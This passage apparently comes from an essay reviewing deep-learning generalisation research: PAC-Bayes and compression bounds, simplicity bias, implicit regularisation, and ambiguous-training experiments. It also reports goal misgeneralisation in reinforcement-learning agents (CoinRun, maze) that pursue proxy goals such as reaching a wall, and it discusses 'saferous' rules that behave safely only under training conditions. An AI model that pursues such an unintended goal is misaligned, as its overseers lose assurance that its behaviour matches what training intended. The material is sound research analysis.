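Neural networks are too flexible for bounds of this sort. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) give the example of a two-layer network with over a million weights, trained on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The standard bounds for such a network are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing better than guessing. One could still hope that training only ever reaches a small part of the functions the network can represent, and that the theory applies to that part.

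In 2017 Zhang and co-authors published an experiment that made this hard to believe. Ordinary networks trained on a standard image dataset with random labels fitted those labels almost perfectly. With the real labels, the same networks fitted the training data and also did well on new pictures. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if training could reach only a small class of rules, a network trained on random labels would have a high training error, because its true error is bound to be high. With ten equally common categories, the true error is 90%, but the training error was close to zero. A margin between the two errors that covers everything training can reach, for any source of data, therefore has to be about 90 percentage points.

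Zhang and co-authors also switched off the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. The networks did slightly worse on new pictures but still generalised well.

These results did not rule out bounds that depend on the trained network, for instance on the size of its weights, since networks trained on real labels might score better on such measures. Researchers proposed several bounds of this kind. Nagarajan and Kolter challenged the whole approach in 2019, and the LessWrong essay *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes their work in detail. They first trained small networks on increasing amounts of MNIST data. The true error fell, while the proposed bounds rose.

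They then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence provably fails although learning succeeds. Each input has a few coordinates with a fixed signal for its class and a huge number of coordinates with random noise. A linear classifier trained on these inputs learns the signal but also stores the noise of every training example. It still does well on new inputs, because their noise is unrelated to the stored noise, which therefore hardly affects its predictions. But if the noise in each training example is reversed, the classifier gets every example wrong, even though the source was just as likely to produce the reversed dataset as the original. A uniform bound has to cover that combination of classifier and dataset, so its margin must be close to 1.

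In this example, the error on the reversed dataset is far above the true error. For safety we care about the opposite case. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the example does not rule out a one-sided bound, which only limits how far true error can exceed training error. They also prove that one-sided uniform convergence fails in a different problem, linear regression with many irrelevant features, even though learning still works there. So uniform convergence is not necessary for good generalisation, and its absence is no evidence that a network will generalise badly.

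### Bounds from compressed networks

The prior-weighted bound avoids much of this problem because each rule has its own margin. A class can contain rules that fit pure noise without increasing the margins of the rules that do not. For a neural network, it is difficult to find a prior that gives the trained network enough weight.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a learner that ends with a distribution Q over rules instead of a single rule. In one common version, the average true error under Q exceeds the average training error by at most

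λ/8n + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ

for any λ fixed in advance. KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q departs from the prior P. At the best value of λ the expression equals √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/2n], which is the earlier margin with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln(1/P(h)). The advantage is that one doesn't pay for precision the network does not need. If a weight works equally well anywhere in an eighth of its prior range, it costs three bits, whereas its exact value to sixteen binary places would cost sixteen. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with random variation in their weights. Wilson notes that their bounds were informative for MNIST with its real labels and vacuous with random ones.

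To compute a compression bound, one trains a network, compresses it, and uses the compressed file's length in bits as the description length in the formula, with a small addition to mark where the file ends. Wilson cites a bound of this kind from 2022, under which a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 95% confidence. To get a margin of 16.6 points from the simple formula above, with 50,000 training pictures and no training errors, the network would have to be compressed to less than 4,000 bits, or about 500 bytes.

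Language models posed further problems, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) addressed in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The bound requires independent examples, but successive tokens (the words and word fragments that a model predicts) are not independent, so the researchers counted each document as one example. The bound also requires a loss with a maximum, but language models are usually scored by log loss, which has no upper limit. They mixed the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which keeps every probability away from zero and so limits the loss. To make the network compressible, they started from random weights and trained only a short list of numbers that determined all the changes to those weights. They then rounded these numbers coarsely, encoded them, and counted the bits this took, plus the bits needed to record their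 own choices, such as the length of the list.

The main results were for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Losses are in bits per token, and lower is better.

| Model | Guaranteed loss | Measured loss on held-back text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in compressed form | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Trained normally | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The compressed model has a meaningful guarantee, since its bound of 12.12 is below the 15.62 for random guessing, but Lotfi and colleagues report that it often wrote ungrammatical text. The normal model performs far better but has no useful guarantee. The bound on how often the compressed model's first guess is wrong was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bounds were about as good for models of up to 849 million parameters, and slightly better on loss per token, whereas older theory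 would predict worse guarantees for larger models.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens as the data points. Because a training set has vastly more tokens than documents, this approach requires much less compression. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and describe these as the first for models that people deploy and that write good text. Their method uses martingales, which handle dependent data by comparing each loss with the loss expected given everything before it. But such a guarantee is most naturally read as covering new continuations of the training text, which is narrower than covering new documents. Wilson also cites 2025 work by Finzi and co-authors, whose bounds match the known relation between a language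 model's size, its data and its loss.

### Is deep learning mysterious?

Wilson uses these results to argue that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. He says three ingredients reproduce the behaviour that surprised people: a flexible class of rules, a training objective that requires fitting the data, and a soft preference for simple rules among those that fit. The penalised polynomial from the first section has all three. With powers up to 150, it fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, behaves similarly on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It fits the training labels perfectly even when some are wrong, and its accuracy on new pictures declines gradually as the number of wrong labels increases.

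A related surprise is double descent, in which error on new inputs falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains parameters. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show it with polynomials. The error peaks when there are as many parameters as data points. Beyond the peak, many polynomials fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest coefficients, which favours low powers. They also varied the strength of this bias towards low powers. It had no effect when there were fewer parameters than data points, but beyond that it could make the error larger or smaller. The polynomial example supports Wilson's claim that double descent is not special to neural networks, although Lavie and colleagues present it as a striking departure from classical statistics.

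Zhang and co-authors proposed that a good measure of generalisation must at least distinguish a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels. Wilson points out that compressed size does this. It explains less well why networks can fit some noise with so little loss of accuracy on new data. Suppose 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no problem are wrong at random and a network fits all of them. Its description must then contain the pattern of wrong labels, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The prior-weighted margin therefore stays at about 0.40 however much data there is, while the network's true error may be barely above 10%.

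Sterkenburg and colleagues make a more basic objection to the newer accounts. In the older theory, a theorem connects the smallness of a class to good generalisation, and it holds whatever the world is like. The newer accounts treat "simplicity" as a property of a single function, such as having a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting that property to generalisation. They discuss compression bounds as a possible exception, but these are tight only when the rules that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the problem. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

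The earlier objection about the choice of language also arises here. Wilson answers that a translator between two programming languages takes up kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. But it is not negligible for CIFAR-10, because one kilobyte is 8,000 bits, twice the length of the whole description that the simple formula allowed.

Both sides are right about different claims. Once somebody has trained a network and compressed it under a scheme fixed in advance, they can measure its compressed size, and the guarantee follows without assuming that the world is simple. Explaining why this network was compressible, or predicting that the next one will be, does require an assumption about how the learner's inductive bias matches the data. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* concludes that nobody has yet produced a bound that explains generalisation in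 practice, which seems fair on the evidence above.

### New kinds of input and rare failures

All of these bounds concern average loss on inputs from the same source as the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists changes of distribution, adversarial inputs and the transfer of skills to new tasks among the things classical bounds do not address. Suppose the safe rule takes 1,000 bits, and the "saferous" rule from the previous section, which is safe only while some condition holds, takes 1,020. With 10,000 examples, their margins are 0.187 and 0.188. Both guarantees are correct, but neither covers what happens once the condition stops holding.

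A bound may also apply to a loss that doesn't measure the behaviour in question. The bounds for language models limit how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. A chatbot that helps with a dangerous request might still predict such text very well.

Even on familiar inputs, a margin of 0.019 allows 19,000 errors per million. A sharper bound applies to rules with no training errors, since a rule with true error ε gets n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn). The margin then becomes (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n, or about 0.0007 for the 1,000-bit rule and a million examples. Reducing it to one in a million would take nearly 700 million independent labelled examples, and the rule would have to get all of them right.

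Giving more serious errors more weight in the loss does not help, because the margin in the general theorem is proportional to the range of the loss. If an ordinary error counts as 1 and a disastrous one as 1,000, the margin of 0.019 becomes 19. Disastrous errors on one input in fifty would add only 20 to the average loss, so we could barely use the bound to distinguish a system that made them from one that never did.

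## Which functions neural networks favour

Compression bounds show that some trained networks are compressible, but they do not explain why training produces such networks. Some researchers have studied this by giving a small network random weights many times and counting how often it computes each function. Others have replaced gradient descent with random search, which helps separate the optimiser's influence from the architecture's.

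### Counting the functions of random networks

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. The network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and could compute any of these functions with the right weights.

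The researchers drew all the weights at random from a normal distribution, as is usual before training, but did not train the network. They ran it on all 128 input combinations, recorded the string of outputs, and repeated this 10⁸ times with new weights. The fraction of draws that produce a function f is an estimate of its prior probability P(f).

A few functions came up very often in the 10⁸ draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of getting any function twice would be less than one in 10²². Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common function appears a tenth as often as the most common one. For seven inputs, this law gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89.

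To find out whether the common functions were simple, Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity K of each string with a Lempel-Ziv method, which counts the new patterns that a compression program meets as it reads the string. The probabilities fell steeply with complexity, roughly within the limit

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are the same for all functions. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. Any prior is a simplicity bias in some language, so it matters that this measure of complexity was not designed around the network. Other measures gave similar results.

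### When the preference is too weak

A preference for simple functions could accompany good generalisation without causing it. Testing for causation requires changing the preference and seeing whether generalisation changes too. This is hard with the popular ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, because the scale of the random initial weights barely affects the preference. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh units, which squash every input to between −1 and 1. A tanh network whose initial weights have a large variance enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, and its preference for simple functions weakens.

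One experiment compared networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks where it was 8. Each kind was trained from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, until it got all 64 right, and then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks with small initial weights made far fewer test errors than those with large ones. When it was very complex, both did badly.

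Even the second kind of network had a strong preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The total probability of all functions at that level is therefore proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

If a is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what the researchers found for the network with small weights. If a is 0.7, a given function of complexity 20 is 2⁶³ times as likely as one of complexity 110. But there are so many more functions of complexity 110 that a random draw is 134 million times as likely to have complexity 110 as complexity 20. "Neural networks prefer simple functions" is therefore too vague a premise for a claim about generalisation,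 since it is true of both networks and only one generalised well.

The researchers also discarded every function above a maximum complexity. Raising this maximum beyond the target's complexity made little difference for the network with small weights, but steadily increased the random learner's errors. This agrees with Wilson's point that a soft preference can have the same effect as a hard restriction.

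A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. A preprint of the same study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that multiplying the measured prior by this factor gave a good prediction of the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for several targets and training-set sizes. In this small system, the untrained network therefore largely determined what training would find. The evidence for real images is less direct because those networks were too big for the full calculation. Larger initial weights again led to more complex random functions and to worse accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

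### Why wide networks often compute what narrow ones can

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that a preference of this kind can arise from redundancy alone. Suppose a narrow "teacher" network gives the correct labels. A wider "student" network computes the same function whenever some of its units copy the teacher's and its other units have output weights of zero. The input weights of those other units can then take any values, so many settings of the student's weights give the teacher's function.

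Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have ten inputs, one hidden layer and one output, and each weight can take 16 values, including zero. The teacher has three hidden units and the student has 1,000. Copying the teacher fixes only 1,030 of the student's 11,000 weights. These are the 30 input weights of three hidden units and all 1,000 output weights, which must be zero for the other 997 units. A student with uniformly random weights therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least 16⁻¹⁰³⁰, whereas a function that can only be computed by fixing all 11,000 weights has a probability of about 16⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰.

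Now consider a learner that draws random students until one fits all the training data, a procedure known as guess-and-check. The teacher's function always fits, so the learner needs no more than about 1/p draws on average. It is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that was fixed before it saw the data, and the usual bound for a finite class applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is below ε once the number of examples exceeds

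(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The student network in this example needs about 57,000 training samples for an error below 5% with 95% confidence. A bound that counts all the student's weights would require about 610,000. Buzaglo and colleagues also show that, among networks that fit the training data, the fraction that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as data are added.

The guarantee also depends on how the weights are arranged. If each unit in the student has an extra weight that scales its output, setting that one weight to zero is enough to switch the unit off. Between two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with 30 units per layer in the teacher, the proof then requires fixing about 2,900 weights instead of 30,030. This makes the guarantee much stronger for the design with scaling weights, even though both designs can compute practically the same functions.

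The theorem relies on the empirical assumption that a narrow teacher exists, and it mainly covers networks whose weights take a limited set of values. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the argument to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher has zero probability when weights are continuous, so they count near-copies, which requires the teacher's function to stay nearly the same when its weights change slightly. For a teacher of width w and depth d, a student of width W and depth D, and n examples, the error is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

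Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some labels. Their proof adds to the teacher a small component that memorises the corrupted labels as narrow spikes and leaves the function almost unchanged elsewhere. When a constant share of the labels is corrupted, the bound is on the order of that share times W. For a student of width 1,000, the bound guarantees nothing unless far fewer than one label in 1,000 is corrupted.

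### Random search against gradient descent

If most networks that fit the training data generalise well, gradient descent might not be needed to find one that does. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this "volume hypothesis" in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by training small networks without gradients, including by guess-and-check. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

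*Neural Redshift* (2024) traces Chiang's findings to the way a network's weights determine its function. The findings held under a different loss function but disappeared when an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions replaced the ordinary network.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the result of Chiang and colleagues' comparison between gradient descent and random search depended on the networks' initial weights. They trained 2,000 small image-recognition networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from sevens, using only 16 pictures. With the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent reached an average accuracy of 83.6% on new pictures and random search reached 82.8%. With standard initial weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while random search's accuracy hardly changed.

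The original weights were so large, and the network's outputs so extreme, that the loss was nearly zero as soon as the network classified every training picture correctly. Gradient descent then had almost nothing left to reduce and stopped improving. Random search does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a layer in these networks by the same positive number does not change which class they choose.

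Guessing would have scored 50%, so in this experiment the architecture accounts for the rise from there to about 83%, and a well-initialised optimiser accounts for a further 13 points. The networks that gradient descent finds are therefore unusually good even among those that fit the training data. The comparison used so few pictures because random search gets harder very quickly as data are added.

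Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess-and-check is worse than gradient descent in one case. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof. The task is to recover a large table of numbers with a simple structure (a low-rank matrix) from a few weighted sums of its entries. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices, which makes it a simplified neural network.

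| Evidence | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, experiments on pictures | Gradient descent improves, random search hardly changes | Both get worse |
| Alexander and colleagues, recovering a table | Random search falls to chance, gradient descent does well | Random search improves, gradient descent does well |

The fall with width occurs because the entries of a very wide random product behave almost like independent random numbers, so learning some combinations of them gives no information about the others. This is compatible with Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, whose guarantee also weakens with width. In the earlier example, a student with 100,000 hidden units would need 5.5 million examples instead of 57,000. The two results on depth conflict, and Alexander and colleagues suspect that other factors influenced the experiments.

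### The margin that gradient descent prefers

The best-known theorem about the bias of gradient descent concerns linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. When one line can separate the classes without error, many others usually can too. Soudry and co-authors proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the usual loss converges in direction to the line with the largest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest training example. The loss has no explicit term for the margin, so researchers call this an implicit bias.

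This bias arises because the loss never reaches zero. An example at distance m from the line contributes about e^(−sm) to the loss once the size s of the weights is large, and gradient descent keeps increasing s to reduce the loss. At s = 20, an example at distance 1 contributes nearly 500 million times as much as one at distance 2. The nearest examples therefore determine almost all further changes in the line's direction, and those changes move the line away from them.

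A large margin protects against small changes in the input, but it does not pick out the rule that the designers wanted. In the earlier spam filter example, the training archive contained badly spelled fraud and well-spelled genuine mail. Suppose the designer codes bad spelling as +3 and good spelling as −3, and a false pretext as +1 and its absence as −1. All the spam is then at (3, 1) and all the genuine mail at (−3, −1), so the largest-margin classifier gives spelling three times the weight of pretext. A fraud in flawless prose, at (−3, 1), scores 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8 and gets through. If the designer had changed only the units for pretext, coding it as ±9, the same training examples and optimiser would give this fraud a score of 3 × (−3) + 9 × 9 = 72, and the filter would catch it.

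### Networks trained to fail

Good results could also be explained by an absence of bad solutions, if every network that fits a large dataset happened to generalise. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, ruled this out by training networks to fit the training data and get other data wrong. They minimised

(1 − β) × (usual loss on the training set) + β × (reversed loss on a "poison" set).

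The reversed loss is low when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and β sets the weight of this loss. The poison set came from the same source as the training set.

The normal and the poisoned network had the same architecture and initial weights, and both classified 100% of the training photographs of house numbers correctly. On test photographs, the normal network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. In a smaller problem with two intertwined spirals of points, Huang and colleagues found poisoned solutions close to every stage of the path that ordinary training took.

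They argue that training avoids these solutions because each is surrounded by a relatively small volume of weight space. A good solution usually still works when the weights change, while a poisoned one needs more exact values. In high dimensions, small differences in this tolerance produce huge differences in volume. For a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one they trained, a region 1% narrower in every direction has about 10¹¹⁷⁷ times less volume.

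*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports volume estimates that mostly support this. Adding wrongly labelled examples to subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 typically led to solutions with much smaller volumes. Some CIFAR-10 runs with few added examples were exceptions, which the paper attributes to low test accuracy and numerical error. Volume can therefore explain why ordinary training doesn't produce the 28% network, but not Peleg and Hein's 13 points, because the better networks in their experiment took up the smaller volume.

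Ordinary gradient descent can also reach bad solutions when the loss has not been poisoned. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), researchers trained networks first on random labels and then on the correct ones. The networks fitted the correct labels but generalised badly. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights and also trained on altered copies of the pictures, gradient descent reached good solutions from the same bad start. So whether training avoids bad solutions depends on the starting point and the training recipe.

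### Measuring bias in bits

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, express the amount of bias a task requires as a single number. One chooses a set of hypotheses, a probability distribution over them, and an acceptable error rate ε. The required inductive bias is

I = −log₂(probability that a random hypothesis has a test error of at most ε).

In Mingard's seven-input task, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training combinations. If they are all equally likely, a perfect score on the other 64 combinations requires 64 bits of information, because only one function achieves it. If up to six errors are allowed, 83,278,001 functions qualify and the requirement falls to about 38 bits. If the hypotheses are instead a collection of trained networks, half of which make at most six errors, the same performance requires only one bit beyond what training already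 supplies.

The figure therefore depends on the hypotheses one starts from, as Boopathy and colleagues stress. It also tends to depend on extrapolation, because 38 bits corresponds to one hypothesis in about 220 billion, which is too rare to find by direct sampling. The researchers draw a manageable number of hypotheses, fit a curve to their test errors, and read the probability of a very low error from the curve's tail. They chose the curve from the chi-squared family because, for models that are linear in their weights, random Gaussian weights give squared errors with roughly that distribution. By this measure, neural networks have a great deal of inductive bias compared with other flexible model classes, and tasks with more input dimensions require more of it.

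Such a figure measures the amount of bias but not which functions the bias favours. Two learners can both supply 38 bits of bias and still make different predictions on inputs outside the test.

### Estimating the hidden penalty

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to identify what a training procedure favours. They ask which regulariser, meaning a penalty added to the loss, would have led to the same weights if someone had included it openly. If the final weights minimise the loss plus this penalty, then at those weights

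gradient of the loss + gradient of the penalty = 0.

We can compute the first gradient and use it to solve for the second.

Suppose a model has two weights, the loss is ½(θ₁ − 3)² + ½(θ₂ − 1.5)², and training stops early at θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1. The gradients of the loss there are −1 and −0.5. A penalty of ½λ(θ₁² + θ₂²) has gradients 2λ and λ, so λ = 0.5 cancels both. A penalty of λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂|) has gradient λ for each weight, so no single λ works, because the first weight needs λ = 1 and the second needs λ = 0.5. Of the two penalties, only the squared one explains where training stopped. If the model had only one weight, either penalty would fit exactly with a suitable λ.

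In real networks no candidate penalty fits exactly, so Rudoler and colleagues choose the strength that leaves the smallest mismatch and report how much of the loss gradient the penalty explains. The method recovered penalties they had added deliberately and the squared penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They then applied it to dropout, which switches off random units during training, and measured how dropout's resemblance to a squared penalty varies with the dropout rate and the architecture.

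The method can only test penalties that somebody has proposed, and it cannot easily distinguish penalties with similar gradients. A poor fit may mean that the proposed penalty was wrong or that the gradients were noisy. Even a good fit does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the model, so Rudoler and colleagues recommend retraining with the penalty in place of the original technique. If training ends exactly at a minimum of the loss, the loss gradient is zero and the final weights provide no evidence about the penalty. Researchers must then look at how each training step departed from the gradient.

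### Simple functions and intended functions

In Mingard's experiment, even the network that generalised best usually ended with a function simpler than the target. Such a learner will tend to leave out exceptions that its training examples do not require. Suppose a firm wants its filter to block every request for a password except those from its own help desk. If the archive used for training contains no help-desk messages, a rule that blocks every password request fits it perfectly and is shorter than the intended rule.

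The intended rule can also be simple by one measure and complex by another. Parity, which is whether an even number of inputs are 1, takes one line of code. It can also be written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each specifying the values of some inputs, but on seven inputs that list needs 64 alternatives. Mingard proves in his thesis that random weights in a simplified type of network favour functions that are short when written in this second way, and he treats parity as a special case that generalises badly. A short description of a rule in English or Python is therefore weak evidence that a network will learn it.

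All the accuracy figures above are in-distribution, so they cannot show which rule a network learns when the candidates differ only on other kinds of input. They also come from small networks, or from image classifiers trained from scratch. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in large pretrained models such as GPT-4 comes from "inductive biases well beyond just simplicity", which they do not claim to have measured. With random weights, such a model would almost always produce gibberish, so counting the functions that random weights produce would reveal little about which rule the pretrained model learns from fine-tuning examples.

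## Experiments in which several rules fit the training data

Researchers can find out which of two rules a learner prefers by training it on examples that fit both and testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. The training examples support the two rules equally, so the learner's choice between them must come from its inductive bias. Suppose a learner's only training example is a blue triangle labelled "blick". If it then classifies a red triangle as a blick but not a blue square, it has generalised by shape, and if it does the opposite, it has generalised by colour.

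### Word order or sentence structure

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) applied this design to English questions in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", which fits both a word-order rule (move the first auxiliary verb to the front) and a structural rule (move the main clause's auxiliary to the front). The rules give different results for "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The structural rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the word-order rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

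The researchers generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words and left every question on which the rules disagree out of the training data. They trained 100 copies of each type of network from different random starts. The networks often made irrelevant mistakes on the new questions, such as confusing similar words, so the researchers scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart. The table gives the median share of questions that began with the word required by the structural rule.

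| Memory unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Attention lets a network look back at individual input words while it writes. GRUs and LSTMs are two designs for a network's memory that engineers often treat as interchangeable. Both choices affected which rule the networks learned, although neither has any obvious connection with grammar. One cause seems to be that a GRU keeps its memory values between −1 and 1, which makes it harder for the network to count words. McCoy and colleagues put a similar limit on the LSTM with attention by position, and its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the matching GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

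In a second task, the networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where the verb can agree with its subject ("swims") or with the nearest noun ("swim"). The GRU that had scored 78% on questions scored 0% on this task, so the first task alone would have wrongly suggested a general preference for grammatical structure. Only a network built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed the structural rule on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. Another design intended to encourage structural rules scored 5% on each.

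McCoy and colleagues tested whether the tree-based network could learn a word-order rule at all by training it on data that fitted only one of the rules. It learned either question rule perfectly, as did an ordinary GRU, so the tree-based network's behaviour on the ambiguous data reflected a preference that other training data could override.

They concluded that human-like generalisation about syntax may require built-in grammatical structure, at least for a learner trained only on text. Later work weakens this conclusion. In Futrell and Mahowald's example, changing the training objective was enough to produce the structural rule. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023), which studies the effects of data and architecture, cites a finding that pretraining "imparts a hierarchical inductive bias" to networks that turn one sequence into another.

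### Changing the preference with more varied data

In ordinary photographs, an animal's outline and the texture of its skin usually point to the same label. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by making 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

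Networks also did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but those look so unlike photographs that this difference alone could have caused the failures. The pictures with conflicting cues are better evidence because they keep more of the statistics of natural images.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture was responsible by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, whereas those of the network trained on photographs did so for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures.

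Texture was very useful in the original data. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% on ordinary photographs by the same measure, and 10.0% when trained and tested on repainted ones. It is hard to be sure that two rules fit natural data equally well, so the preference for texture may partly reflect the photographs themselves. Researchers have also tried to change this preference through the architecture, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

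Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

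Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to fetch coins placed anywhere.

A maze game required more varied training data than the coin game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed in larger and larger regions around the corner. Performance improved, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. The 2% figure is therefore specific to the coin experiment, not a general estimate of how much varied data is needed to resolve an ambiguity.

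### Identifying what the agent learned

Moving the coin shows that the agent had not learned to fetch coins reliably, but not what it had learned instead. It might have learned "go right", but the coin had always been next to a wall, so "go to the wall" also fits the training data. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

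The agent's network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. The actor and the critic had therefore generalised differently from the same levels. The researchers could not have discovered this without the permeable wall, because an experiment only distinguishes between the rules it was designed to compare.

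An agent can also succeed by accident, since one that runs to the right will collect many coins in passing. *CoinRun* (2023) later reported that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. The paper credits the agent with only 3.63 percentage points of overperformance, which may come from avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental successes, Langosco and colleagues had used the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin as a baseline. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the baseline implied, so saying that it ignored coins entirely is a slight exaggeration.

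They also offer a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has just stopped working. It compares two kinds of explanation for the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as seeking some reward R, and the other as a device d, a fixed table of responses to what it observes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here η is a prior over possible rewards or devices. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward on the test is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. The researchers tried this definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.067 for paths that wandered because the starting point had moved.

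We infer which reward the agent seeks by multiplying p(τ | R) by η(R), so even describing the goal behind observed behaviour requires an assumption about which goals are likely. The calculation is impractical for complicated environments, and it concerns only behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say they have not shown that their agents contain an internal process that searches for ways to achieve a goal.

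### Retraining with a different random seed

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. In the experiment on English questions, simple recurrent networks with attention by content had a median score of 64%, but individual copies scored from 17% to 90%. The seed alone determined which of the two rules a copy mostly followed.

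In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen found similar variation without constructing ambiguous training data. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

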